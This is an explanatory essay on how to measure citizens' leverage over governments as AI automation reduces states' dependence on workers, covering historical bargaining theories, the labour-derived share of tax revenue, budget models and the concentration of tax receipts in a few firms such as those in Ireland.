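# Measuring citizens' leverage over governments in an automating economy

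## Why governments depend on their citizens

Citizens' leverage over a government is their ability to change what it does by giving or withholding something it needs. Every government needs its people to supply money, labour and soldiers, and to mostly obey the law without being forced to. Politicians who face elections also need votes. Historians and political scientists have long argued that this dependence explains much of why governments treat their populations as well as they do, and that governments first granted several familiar rights in exchange for cooperation.

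Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the subject more pressing. If machines come to do much of the work that people now do, governments may need their citizens less, even if elections, courts and parliaments carry on as before. Measuring leverage is a way to find out whether this is happening, but it is difficult, partly because leverage is easy to mistake for other good qualities in a government.

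### Leverage, dependence, accountability and responsiveness

Citizens' leverage comes from their government's dependence on them, which is how much it would lose if they withheld their taxes, work, compliance, votes or service. Accountability is citizens' ability to make rulers explain themselves and to reward or punish them. Responsiveness is how closely policy follows what citizens want.

Imagine a king who owns a rich gold mine, which foreign contractors run and foreign troops guard. He collects no taxes and holds no elections, but he is kind and builds the hospitals his subjects ask for. He is highly responsive to his subjects, but he is not accountable to them, and they have no leverage over him because they have nothing he needs. If his son would rather spend the money on something else, the hospitals will close and his subjects will be unable to stop him. While the old king was alive,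 a visitor who looked only at the hospitals could not have told this kingdom from a well-run democracy.

A government can also depend on people who have little leverage over it. For example, a colony whose income comes from plantations depends completely on the labourers, who may have almost no say in how it is run.

### What citizens supply, and when they can withhold it

Governments depend on their citizens mainly for money, work, compliance, votes, and service as soldiers and officials. Work here includes private jobs as well as public ones, because governments also rely on the private economy they tax.

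Compliance is the least visible of the five. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, point out that a government can rule by coercion alone, but then has to pay to monitor people, reward those who obey and punish those who don't. A government avoids most of that expense when people think it has the right to give orders.

Rulers depend on soldiers and officials because no ruler can govern alone. In the economist Roger Myerson's account, supporters help a leader win power because they expect a reward, but once the rivals are beaten, the leader may no longer need broad support and may be tempted to break the promise. Because supporters can foresee this, a leader bound by a constitution to keep promises can have an advantage over an absolute ruler in recruiting them. This helps explain why rulers would agree to limits on their own power when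 a one-off payment might seem cheaper.

Citizens gain leverage from something they provide only if the government needs it, they can withhold it, and enough of them can act together. The gold-mine king doesn't need what his subjects could provide. Wage earners often can't withhold tax, because employers deduct it before paying them. Levi and her co-authors mention Australian workers in the 1970s who were in this position and protested against a system that let the well-off evade tax easily. Individuals have the least control over the third condition, joint action. One person who refuses to pay a tax gets a court summons, but the governments of Tanzania and Uganda had a bigger problem when large numbers of people evaded and resisted levies they thought grossly unjust.

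*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) presents a single model meant to cover lobbying, protest, elections and conflict. In this model, exit means leaving or evading, voice means complaining or protesting, and loyalty means putting up with things. A government may listen to complaints out of decency, but it has a much stronger reason to listen when the people complaining could also stop supplying something it needs.

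### Rights in exchange for resources

The best-known historical argument about leverage is that states conceded rights because they needed resources. In *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), the sociologist Charles Tilly starts from the French Revolution. Until 1792, France distinguished "active" citizens, men of some wealth who paid taxes and could vote, from "passive" citizens, who could not vote. The constitution of that autumn dropped the distinction, largely on the grounds that men who might have to fight for a government should help choose it. Servants, vagabonds and criminals still could not vote.

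In March 1793 the French Republic called for a large levy of troops, and much of the country resisted. In Seysses, a village near Toulouse, an armed crowd gathered the day before the villagers were due to choose their recruits, shouting that people should kill the "patriots" who supported the regime. The authorities sent in at least two hundred National Guards and made the residents pay for them.

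Tilly thinks that something like this happened across Western Europe. Armies grew enormously after about 1750, and mercenaries became less attractive to rulers, who turned to their own populations for troops and for the taxes to pay them. People resisted, sometimes passively and sometimes by rebellion. Rulers responded with repression, persuasion and bargaining, and the struggle produced enforceable rights and duties on both sides. Ten years earlier, Tilly had written that popular resistance to "coercive exploitation" forced would-be power holders to concede protection and accept limits on themselves. He uses the term "binding consultation" for arrangements in which rulers must heed citizens about who governs and how. One of his conditions for it is extensive taxation at home, as opposed to revenue that the state draws directly from exports.

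Margaret Levi, a political scientist, reached a similar conclusion from the study of taxes in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). In her model, rulers take as much revenue as they can, limited by the bargaining power of the people they tax and the cost of negotiating, monitoring and enforcing. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* predicts from this that rulers who rely heavily on taxpayers have to bargain with them, provide more public goods and accept more accountability, while rulers whose taxpayers have little to bargain with provide less and coerce more. *A predatory democracy?* applies the model to classical Athens, where politicians bargained with a poor majority, and finds the same drive to maximise revenue. So even when most citizens have leverage over their government, it may still treat some of them harshly.

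The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis argues in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015) that this account gets the origin of parliaments backwards. Levi had written that English monarchs were in a weaker bargaining position than French ones and so conceded more. Boucoyannis replies that the English crown was unusually strong before Parliament existed. Representation began as a duty that kings imposed. They commanded nobles to attend Parliament, and ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind their communities to whatever the meeting agreed, usually a tax. In France, where local groups were independent enough to bargain hard, no national system of representation took hold.

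This is a serious objection to bargaining as an explanation of how parliaments began. It is less damaging to the claim that matters today, because Boucoyannis allows that bargaining may well be key at later stages, when institutions survive, admit new groups or grant further rights. Taxation also plays a role in her own explanation. Nobles who paid taxes had a reason to support the body that set them, and assemblies withered where the crown left nobles untaxed.

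### The argument about AI and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks what would happen if this history reversed. It examines how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. It argues that states serve people as "a byproduct of their dependence on human participation and support" rather than by nature.

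Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that citizens control states. Explicit control works through elections and other formal means of public input. Implicit control comes from the government's dependence on its citizens. A government that needs healthy, educated and reasonably content people has a reason to look after them, whatever the constitution provides. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control may be more important, and they think people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a state that could do without its population. They describe three places where AI could weaken implicit control.

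One reason governments depend on their citizens is tax revenue. Governments now have a financial motive to support education, innovation and skilled work because these generate much of their revenue. If AI systems produce a large part of output, more tax revenue will come from the profits of those systems and the motive will fade. This situation has been compared with that of rentier states, which rely mainly on income from oil or another scarce resource.

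Governments also depend on their security forces. Police officers and soldiers come from the population, so if a government treats the population badly enough, they may overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders, as individuals or as whole units. Autonomous weapons would weaken both checks. Automated surveillance might let a government predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on anyone.

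Governments also depend on citizens to run the legal system. People now write, interpret and enforce the law, and they use discretion at each step. If AI systems did more of the drafting and judging, people would have less discretion, and the law might grow so complicated that citizens could not use it without help from AI.

Governments could come to depend less on their citizens without anyone planning it. States compete with one another, automated administration is cheap, and software, if its owners can control it, does not take bribes or build its own power base. The early results might look rather good, with less crime, less petty corruption, higher revenue and more efficient services. Elections would continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring voters. This change would be harder to detect because several of the figures by which people now judge governments would be improving.

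Redistribution may not solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues observe that if the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone from the proceeds, citizens come to need the state more than it needs them, which shifts leverage from citizens to the state. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts their diagnosis and urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to care for their populations. Such taxes might well keep public services running, but they would also speed up the shift to revenue that does not depend on workers.

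The argument rests on reasoning supported by history and analogy. The section on states does not estimate how much governments depend on citizens today or how policy would change if they depended on them less. The history, drawn from Tilly and Levi, covers only rulers who came to need more from their citizens and conceded more in return. Rulers who come to need less may not take those concessions back, because rights create habits, organisations and courts that outlast the original bargain.

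### The objection from the vote

The main objection is that a citizen with a vote keeps formal power even if the state needs nothing else from her. Machines cannot supply votes, because the law counts only those that citizens cast, and a vote keeps its value when the voter loses her job. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet parties compete for their votes. France gave women the vote in the 1940s without ever having conscripted them. As long as politicians must win elections to hold office, they depend on citizens regardless of automation.

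Levi and her co-authors give this view some support. Democracy, "once actually in force", limits what leaders can do and lets voters punish the untrustworthy, and a parliament's control of the budget makes it hard for a ruler to break important commitments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also helps the objector, because it holds that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Relying on AI, or delegating to it for a time, does not count as disempowerment. An electorate that can still throw out a government and reverse its policies is therefore not permanently disempowered.

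Elections are usually said to depend on people's power to enforce the result. A president who loses an election leaves because officials would otherwise stop taking orders, soldiers would not fire on the crowds, and strikes or unpaid taxes would make the country ungovernable. If the government no longer needed those people, the loser would have less reason to go. Kulveit and colleagues add that elected politicians might come to rely on AI systems for advice on what laws to pass and even on what the law is, so voters would be choosing people who decide less.

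Both sides have a point. Their disagreement is largely about an empirical question that is almost never tested in a settled democracy: how much of an election's force comes from the rule itself, and how much from what citizens could do if somebody broke it.

### Rules, practice and dependence

An indicator is something people can count that stands in for something they cannot observe directly. Turnout, for example, is an indicator of how far citizens use their vote. But it can mislead. The Soviet Union regularly reported turnout above 99 per cent in elections that offered no choice.

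Indicators of citizens' power can describe the formal rules, what happens in practice, or the government's underlying dependence on its citizens. The table gives an example of each type of indicator for each of the five things citizens supply.

| What citizens supply | Formal rule | Actual practice | Underlying dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Parliament must approve taxes | Parliament sometimes amends or rejects a budget | Revenue the state would lose if workers stopped paying |
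| Work | The law permits strikes | Strikes take place and win concessions | Output and services that would stop |
| Compliance | Courts can overturn government orders | Ministers obey the rulings | Cost of enforcing the law on an unwilling population |
| Votes | The constitution sets election dates | Incumbents lose and leave | Whether a government could carry on after ignoring the result |
| Soldiers and officials | The law forbids unlawful orders | Units have refused such orders | Number of people a crackdown would need |

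A government's dependence on its citizens is harder to measure than its laws, which researchers can read, or its practices, which they can observe with more effort. Dependence concerns what would happen if citizens withheld something the government needs, and mostly they do not. Researchers have to infer it from accounts, staffing figures or the rare occasions when people did refuse.

Tilly's own measure of democracy does not include governments' dependence on their citizens. He rates regimes from 0 to 1 on how broad citizenship is, how equal it is, how far rulers must consult citizens, and how well citizens are protected from arbitrary state action. He put the average Western European regime of the mid-1990s at roughly 0.80, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.85. In his theory, domestic taxation and mass recruitment cause high scores but are not part of them. A country could therefore stop taxing wages and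 replace its soldiers with machines without any immediate change in its scores. If Tilly is right about the causes, the scores should eventually fall, but his theory gives no timescale. Democracy indices, which combine many judgements about a country's institutions into one score, also deal mainly with rules and practice.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human political influence by tracking how complex legislation is, what role AI plays in policymaking, courts and security forces, and how much traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point to measure against. Government revenue is the easiest thing to measure first, because governments already keep detailed accounts of who pays them.

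## How much government revenue comes from work

The labour-derived revenue share is the proportion of government revenue that comes from taxes on work: income tax on wages, payroll taxes and social contributions (the compulsory payments that fund pensions and health insurance in many countries). It roughly shows how much revenue a government would lose if its citizens stopped working. In rich countries, it averages a little under half of all tax revenue.

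A high share shows dependence but does not by itself give workers leverage, since it is mostly employers who hand the money over.

### Calculating the share

The best comparable figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries. According to its *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), income tax on individuals (heading 1100) raised an average of 8.2 per cent of GDP in 2023, social contributions (2000) raised 8.8 per cent and payroll taxes (3000) raised 0.5 per cent. Together they made up 52 per cent of total tax revenue, which averaged 33.7 per cent of GDP.

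That figure is too high, because people also pay income tax on dividends, rents and pensions. A better calculation counts only the fraction of income tax that falls on wages, written here as *w*:

$$\text{labour-derived share} = \frac{w \times T_{1100} + T_{2000} + T_{3000}}{T_{\text{total}}}$$

Ordinary government accounts don't record *w*. The international classification separates out capital gains at most, and many countries can't do even that. The OECD (2025) partly fills this gap with a breakdown of income tax by source for 29 countries, using a method from the European Commission. Most EU countries use a sample of tax returns to work out how much of each person's income comes from employment, self-employment, capital, or pensions and benefits, then divide the tax accordingly. Others use returns already grouped by income bracket, or start from the tax that employers withhold.

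In these 29 countries, tax on employment income averaged 6.0 per cent of GDP, out of total income tax of 8.6 per cent, so *w* is about 0.7. If the same fraction held for all 38 countries, the average labour-derived share would be about 45 per cent.

Counting all personal income tax as revenue from work can make a country look much more reliant on its workers than it is. Denmark, which has almost no social contributions, gets 57 per cent of its tax revenue from personal income tax, but only about 39 per cent from income tax on wages. A quarter of its personal income tax comes from pensions and benefits.

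The OECD figures also leave out governments' non-tax revenue. A government that earns a lot from oil or state companies depends on its workers less than this calculation suggests, and the denominator should include its non-tax revenue.

### Income and taxes that are hard to classify

A self-employed plumber's profit is mostly payment for work, with a small return on the van and tools. The OECD puts self-employment income in a separate category, which can also include dividends from companies with only a few owners. Counting this category as work would add about three percentage points to the average share of revenue that comes from work. The classification matters more in Poland, where self-employment yields 38 per cent of income tax.

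People can also move income from one category to another. In the Netherlands, the share of income tax that came from employment fell from 64 to 56 per cent between 2022 and 2023 because business owners paid themselves profits early, ahead of a 2024 tax reform. A researcher looking only at the Dutch series might have mistaken this for a sudden fall in the importance of paid work. Capital income made a negative contribution to Dutch income tax because of mortgage interest deductions.

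The law requires employers to pay their own social contributions, but economists usually treat these as taxes on labour, reasoning that employers recover much of the cost by paying lower wages. Who bears the cost hardly matters for measuring a government's dependence on work, because the payment stops when the job ends.

Value added tax (VAT) is harder to attribute to work, because much of it comes out of wages but no tax office knows whether a shopper is spending a salary, a pension or a dividend. Taxes on goods and services raise 10.4 per cent of GDP on average in the OECD. If 60 per cent of that came from people spending their wages, which is only an assumption, work would account for about 63 per cent of tax revenue instead of 45. The main figure should probably leave VAT out, because people who lose their jobs go on spending benefits or savings. But a finance ministry estimating how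 much revenue it would lose in a wave of layoffs should include some of it.

### Two figures for the United States

The research organisation RAND published two different figures in 2026 for how much US government revenue comes from work. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, August 2026) reported that 84 per cent of federal revenue in 2024 came from individual taxes or payroll taxes, and described both as "collected from labor income". *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger, November 2026) put the contribution of labour taxes at about two-thirds. Price is a co-author of both papers, so the difference is unlikely to be a disagreement about the facts.

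The higher figure most likely includes all individual income tax, and the lower one only the part that falls on work. Payroll taxes made up about 35 per cent of federal revenue in 2024, and individual income tax about 49 per cent. Labour taxes would come to two-thirds of revenue if about 32 of those 49 points, or roughly 65 per cent of income tax, came from work. That share is close to the average in the OECD's breakdown. The rest would come from investors, business owners and pensioners. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts labour taxes at about three quarters of federal revenue, using 2023 data from a Congressional report. That would mean over 80 per cent of income tax came from work, which seems high unless the figure includes a good deal of business income.

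Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* gives the 84 per cent figure without its qualifications, calling it "tax on workers" alongside a figure of 42 per cent for the United Kingdom. The American figure includes tax on capital and covers only the federal government, leaving out states and cities, which rely more on sales and property taxes. In the OECD's data for all levels of government, income tax and social contributions made up 63.5 per cent of tax revenue in the United States in 2023 and 49.3 per cent in the United Kingdom, a gap of 14 points rather than 42.

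### What has happened so far

The OECD's figures show no sign that automation has begun to erode taxes on work. Tax revenue averaged 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024, the highest on record, and the OECD attributes the rise to labour taxes. Income tax revenue grew relative to GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with data, and social contributions in 26, as governments raised effective tax rates on labour. The OECD's *Tax revenue context*, a chapter that draws on a 2026 survey of governments, still uses these 2024 figures.

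In the new breakdown of income tax, the share from employment fell in 19 countries and rose in only eight between 2011 and 2023, while the share from capital rose in 18. Income tax on wages also grew relative to GDP in 18 of the 29 countries, but income tax from other sources grew faster, often from a very low base. Income tax on capital is still worth only about 0.5 per cent of GDP on average.

Between 2000 and 2023, the combined share of income tax, social contributions and payroll taxes in the average OECD country's tax revenue fell only from 53 to 52 per cent. This gives some support to the view that economies adapt to new technology, though almost all of that period came before AI systems could do long stretches of office work on their own. The OECD also published final figures for 2023 only in late 2025, so on the same timetable a sharp change in 2026 would not appear in final data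 until late 2028.

### The budget identity

An accounting identity shows how a change in who earns the income affects the budget. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, use one that comes to this in simpler notation:

$$b = g - (t_L\,\ell + t_K\,k + t_C\,c + r)$$

Here $b$ is the government's deficit before interest payments, as a share of value added (the economy's total income, which is close to GDP). Spending on public services is $g$. Labour's share of income is $\ell$, and the rest, $k$, goes to capital. Private consumption, $c$, is everything not spent on public services. The tax rates on labour, capital and private consumption are $t_L$, $t_K$ and $t_C$, and $r$ is all other taxes minus benefits and other spending.

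Suppose a government taxes labour at 40 per cent, capital at 20 per cent and consumption at 15 per cent, and that private consumption is 80 per cent of value added. The table shows how revenue, as a percentage of value added, changes as labour's share of income falls.

| Labour's share of income | Labour tax | Capital tax | Consumption tax | Total revenue | Labour-derived share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
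| 60% | 24 | 8 | 12 | 44 | 55% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 12 | 42 | 48% |
| 30% | 12 | 14 | 12 | 38 | 32% |

Each percentage point of income that moves from labour to capital costs the government 0.2 points of revenue, because the tax rate on labour is 20 percentage points higher. When labour's share of income halves, total revenue falls by about a seventh, and the share of revenue that comes from labour falls by more than two-fifths.

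If the government taxes labour and capital at the same rate of 32 per cent, total revenue stays at 44 per cent of value added in every row, but the labour-derived share still halves, from 44 to 22 per cent. A government can therefore protect its budget and still depend much less on its workers. Most research on AI and taxation is about how much money governments have rather than where it comes from.

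### What the models predict

Bastani and colleagues build the identity into a model of an economy with a private sector and tax-funded public services. Machines can do some tasks in each sector, and AI increases that number. The model uses 2023 data for the 27 EU countries, where effective tax rates are 37.0 per cent on labour and 19.6 per cent on both capital and consumption. In the main scenario, machines take over a further 5 per cent of all tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services, and each newly automated task initially costs 20 per cent less.

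The effect on the budget depends on whether governments expand public services. Automation raises wages in this model, which makes teachers and nurses more expensive. If governments let services grow with demand, output rises by 12 per cent but the deficit grows by 0.87 per cent of value added. Nearly all of that increase in the deficit comes from the shift towards capital, which is taxed more lightly. If governments freeze services at their present level, the budget improves by 1.54 per cent of value added. A freeze would be hard to sustain as the country got richer, because people would probably want better hospitals and schools.

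The deficit grows more than three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in Luxembourg and the Netherlands, mainly because Slovakia and Greece have a larger gap between their tax rates on labour and capital. If foreign investors own the new machines, the budget can worsen even when services stay frozen, because income paid abroad escapes the consumption tax and may escape the capital tax.

For the model's main scenario, the identity gives a labour-derived share of about 43 per cent before the change and 40 per cent after it, counting only the taxes in the model. Wage taxes would still raise slightly more money than before because the economy would be larger. This is a modest shift for a fairly modest amount of automation. Bastani and colleagues also try a shock twice as large, and they present all their scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts. Two of their assumptions call for caution.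 They count all self-employed income as capital income, which makes countries such as Greece and Italy look more automated than they are, and they assume that everybody who wants a job has one.

Price and Suresh drop the assumption of full employment. Their four scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the companies that sell AI charge monopoly prices or sell it roughly at cost. They apply the scenarios to a world where AI replaces all human labour and to a transition where it displaces 10 per cent of the workforce.

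If AI companies have monopoly power, most of the wages that workers lose turn into profits. The government can tax those profits, perhaps from only a few firms, but corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. If companies sell AI at cost, competition drives down prices and there is much less profit to tax. New jobs reduce the loss of revenue but don't eliminate it. Price and Suresh compare the loss to that of a recession, even in the case where displaced workers find jobs at similar pay. Losses would be worse if AI replaced highly paid workers first, as Wenger expects, because those workers pay a large share of income tax.

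In the scenario with cheap AI and no new jobs, taxes on wages and profits would both collapse, so the labour-derived share might barely change while the government ran out of money. Anyone using the share should therefore also look at total revenue.

Price and Suresh recommend shifting taxation from labour towards corporate and excise taxes. This is sensible advice for a finance ministry that wants to reduce its risks. But like a tax on AI, the shift would make the government less dependent on workers, even before machines had replaced any of them.

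The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask which taxes could still raise money if AI did most of the work. A tax on wages can't raise more than the wages, so labour taxes become less useful as labour's share of income shrinks. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption. Later, autonomous AI systems might use a large part of output, for example to build more machines. Human consumption would then be too small a tax base, and governments would need to tax the AI systems. In their article for Brookings, they stress that some reforms make sense now, while others would do harm until AI is far more autonomous.

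Citizens would still pay a consumption tax, but if they were living on benefits, the government would only be taking back some of the money it had given them.

### Is the tax base safe?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a think tank in Washington, thinks these worries are overblown. It argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share of income fell dramatically and stayed low for many years. It considers this very unlikely, because most workers displaced by earlier waves of technology moved into new occupations, and it expects the same to happen again. It advises governments to leave the tax base alone and concentrate on spreading AI and retraining workers.

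A calculation that includes economic growth supports part of this argument. With its original tax rates and ten years of 2 per cent annual growth, the government in the worked example would end up with less revenue than it started with only if labour's share of income fell from 60 per cent to about 20 per cent.

Faster growth does more to offset a fall in labour's share of income. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share of American income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. GDP is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, so total labour income is almost unchanged. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, takes the central point to be that a smaller share of a bigger economy can be just as much money.

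John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by up to 216 billion dollars by 2030, as summarised in TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain is smaller than in past booms because more of the new income goes to capital. The top federal tax rate is 37 per cent on wages, but 21 per cent on corporate profits and 23.8 per cent on long-term capital gains (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026).

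ITIF is probably right that revenue would hold up under moderate automation, at least in money terms. But matching last decade's revenue would probably not be enough, because the cost of pensions, hospitals and public salaries tends to grow with the economy. That is why the deficit worsens in the EU model even though tax receipts rise.

Growth does even less to preserve the government's dependence on workers. If the extreme scenario's figures applied to the government in the worked example, its revenue would rise by almost a quarter and workers would pay about as much tax as before, but the share of revenue that comes from work would fall from 55 to 44 per cent. In the ten-year case, where revenue barely stays at its starting level, taxes on work would supply 23 per cent of it.

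## Reliance on a few large taxpayers

When taxes on wages supply less of a government's revenue, other taxes have to supply more. If only a few firms pay most of those taxes, each can have a lot of influence over the government. Wage earners can put pressure on a government by withholding money only if a great many of them act together, but a company that pays a tenth of all revenue can do so alone, by threatening to leave or by building its next factory somewhere else. Governments would face more taxpayers like this if a few AI companies captured most of the profits from automation, as in the monopoly scenario of Price and Suresh.

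### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the share of revenue that the top few payers provide. A second is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of all payers' squared shares, $H = \sum s_i^2$, and runs from almost 0, when there are millions of small payers, to 1, when there is only one. A third is the revenue a government would lose if its largest payer left.

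In a hypothetical state, three firms pay 15, 10 and 5 per cent of revenue and millions of people pay the rest. The top three pay 30 per cent. The index is 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.035, about the same as if 29 equal payers supplied all the revenue. If the largest firm left, the state would lose 15 per cent of its revenue at once, and more later as the firm's former staff and suppliers paid less tax. The table compares this state with two others.

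| Who pays | Top-three share | Herfindahl index | Direct loss if the largest left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms pay 15%, 10% and 5% | 30% | 0.035 | 15% |
| The three firms merge | 30% | 0.090 | 30% |
| Ten firms pay 3% each | 9% | 0.009 | 3% |

The merger changes the other two measures but not the top-three share. All three can make the last state look safer than it is, because its ten firms may all have a bad year together if they all make computer chips. The measures also don't account for whether a firm could leave.

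### Ireland

Ireland collected €32.9 billion of corporation tax in 2025, almost a third of its tax receipts, not counting back taxes that the EU's highest court had ordered Apple to pay. According to *Corporation Tax* (2026), an annual analysis by Revenue, the Irish tax authority, 84,591 companies paid the tax, but 267 of them paid €27 billion of it. The ten largest corporate groups paid 59 per cent. In 2008 the top ten paid 32 per cent, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026), the country's independent budget watchdog.

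Because taxpayer information is confidential, outsiders have to estimate what the largest groups pay. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, an article for the Council, estimates that the top three groups paid 46 per cent of corporation tax in 2024, or about €13 billion, and that two technology groups paid almost €11 billion of that. RTÉ's *Almost half of Corporation Tax paid by three multinationals, says fiscal watchdog* reports that the three are understood to be Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly. Turner (2026), in *Fiscal warning*, reports that the Council's estimate for 2025 is about 43 per cent. Cronin admits that these estimates are cruder than the Council would like, so the small fall may not mean much.

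These are shares of corporation tax only. Based on the totals in Revenue's *Headline Results 2025*, the top three groups' corporation tax is roughly 11 per cent of all taxes and social insurance. The Herfindahl index for all of that revenue would be between 0.005 and 0.013, depending on how the payments are split among the three. Ireland's revenue is therefore much less concentrated than the invented state's, though the boards of three groups still control about a ninth of it.

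Foreign-owned manufacturing, technology and finance firms in Ireland paid over €19 billion in corporation tax in 2024 and another €13 billion in payroll taxes and VAT, the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council found. Their share of the country's payroll taxes and VAT rose from 11 per cent in 2017 to 18 per cent in 2024. The payroll taxes rightly count towards the labour-derived revenue share, but the employers decide whether the jobs stay in Ireland, so a country can get most of its revenue from wages and still depend heavily on a few firms.

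Ireland's Department of Finance estimates how much of the country's corporation tax is a windfall, meaning receipts that activity in the Irish economy can't explain. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026), published in June, gives the department's figure for 2025 as €18.4 billion. That is more than half of corporation tax and about an eighth of all government revenue. The estimate for 2026 was €20 billion in June and €18.8 billion by December. Without the windfall, this year's budget surplus would be a deficit of about €11 billion.

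A few firms' decisions can move the national accounts from month to month. Multinationals paid early, lifting September 2026 receipts to €4.9 billion, so the department lowered its near-term forecast (McNally, *Corporation tax receipts jump to €4.9bn in September as multinationals pay early*, 2026). November receipts then reached a record €10.8 billion as a higher minimum tax rate took effect (The Irish Times, *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through*, 2026). The ten groups that had paid most in 2021 paid €13.1 billion in 2022 but only €11.2 billion in 2023, according to Revenue. Total receipts still rose in 2023 because other companies paid more.

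In 2024 the Irish government created two savings funds: the Future Ireland Fund, mainly for the costs of an ageing population, and the Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund. Funds like these could also strengthen a government's bargaining position, because a finance minister who has saved several years' worth of Apple's tax can take the risk that the company will carry out a threat to leave.

But Ireland plans to spend most of the money. In June the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council calculated that the government would save €1 of every €6 of corporation tax between 2026 and 2030. After the October budget, the council lowered its estimate to about €1 in €7 (The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026)). The government intends to transfer €71 billion to its savings funds by 2030 but, Turner reports, expects surpluses of just under €28 billion, so it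 will have to borrow much of what it saves.

The finance minister, Simon Harris, had defended the previous year's large budget package as "necessary to transition away from temporary measures" and to pay for infrastructure (Bloomberg Tax's *Irish Finance Minister Reassures Watchdog of Corporate Tax Plan* (2025)). Ireland may well need the infrastructure, but each permanent programme that relies on the windfall makes it more damaging to lose one of the companies behind it.

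### Taiwan, South Korea and Denmark

Taiwan may depend on a single company for tax revenue about as much as Ireland does. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, recorded about NT$233 billion of income tax in its 2024 accounts, equal to about 6 per cent of Taiwan's total tax revenue, although it owed a little of that tax abroad.

South Korea shows how a bad year for one industry can reduce a government's tax receipts. Memory-chip prices collapsed in 2023, and Samsung Electronics owed no corporate income tax at home for that year. The government collects most of this tax the year after companies earn the profits, so its corporate tax receipts fell in 2024, by about 18 trillion won, or 5 per cent of the previous year's national tax revenue. With the AI boom, SK Hynix, the other big Korean memory-chip maker, went from an operating loss of nearly 8 trillion won in 2023 to a profit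 of 47 trillion in 2025, and corporate tax receipts recovered.

The problem has shown up in Denmark's growth forecasts. The government cut its 2025 forecast from 3 per cent to 1.4 per cent, partly because of weaker prospects for the drug company Novo Nordisk. Weeks later the company announced 9,000 job cuts, about 5,000 of them in Denmark.

None of these downturns was an exercise of power. Samsung paid no tax because it had no profit to tax, not because it wanted something from the government. Concentration measures capture this financial risk as well as leverage, and an observer can't tell from a high score alone which one a government faces.

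### Top earners

Income tax also relies on relatively few people. In the United States, the top 1 per cent of taxpayers paid about 40 per cent of federal income tax in 2022, and those payments made up roughly a fifth of federal revenue. In Britain, the top 1 per cent pay more than a quarter of income tax.

These figures are less alarming than Ireland's, although they look worse, because the American top 1 per cent is about 1.5 million tax returns. The Herfindahl index is close to zero, and the Treasury would lose very little revenue if the largest payer left. Rich taxpayers can still lobby together or respond in the same way to a tax rise, but no single one has the leverage that Apple could have over Ireland. American citizens also owe US tax wherever they live, so they can't escape it by moving abroad unless they give up citizenship. Britain taxes mainly by residence, so moving abroad is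 an easier way to avoid its taxes.

### Power without a threat

Businesses may influence governments even if they never threaten anyone. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in any market economy, because governments need companies to invest and hire but can't order them to, and so have to offer inducements. *The Market as Prison* (1982), also by Lindblom, describes what happens when a government passes a reform that businesses dislike. Each company cuts investment for its own reasons, unemployment rises, and voters blame the government. Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power. Thousands of small firms can have it as well as three large ones, but a large firm can also bargain, because the government knows whose investment it would lose.

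Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the argument with a mathematical model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). They found that a government could tax company owners heavily without reducing investment, as long as it taxed only the profits they did not reinvest.

Suppose a firm spends 100 on a machine that will bring in 110 next year, and the tax rate is 40 per cent. The firm deducts the 100 from this year's taxable profit, which saves it 40 in tax, so the machine costs it 60. Next year it keeps 66 of the 110 after tax. That is a 10 per cent return on the 60, the same return it would earn with no tax.

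The tax can deter investment before it takes effect. If the firm expects the tax next year but can't deduct anything this year, it pays the full 100 for the machine and gets back 66 after tax, so it doesn't buy. A party that looks likely to win an election on a promise to tax profits could therefore cause a slump.

The model also assumes that capital stays in the country. But a company deciding where to book the profit from a patent compares tax rates, and a deduction for machinery will hardly affect its choice. The model's reassuring result is therefore a poor guide to Ireland, where much of the tax comes from profits that companies might be able to report elsewhere.

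### Can the largest payers really leave?

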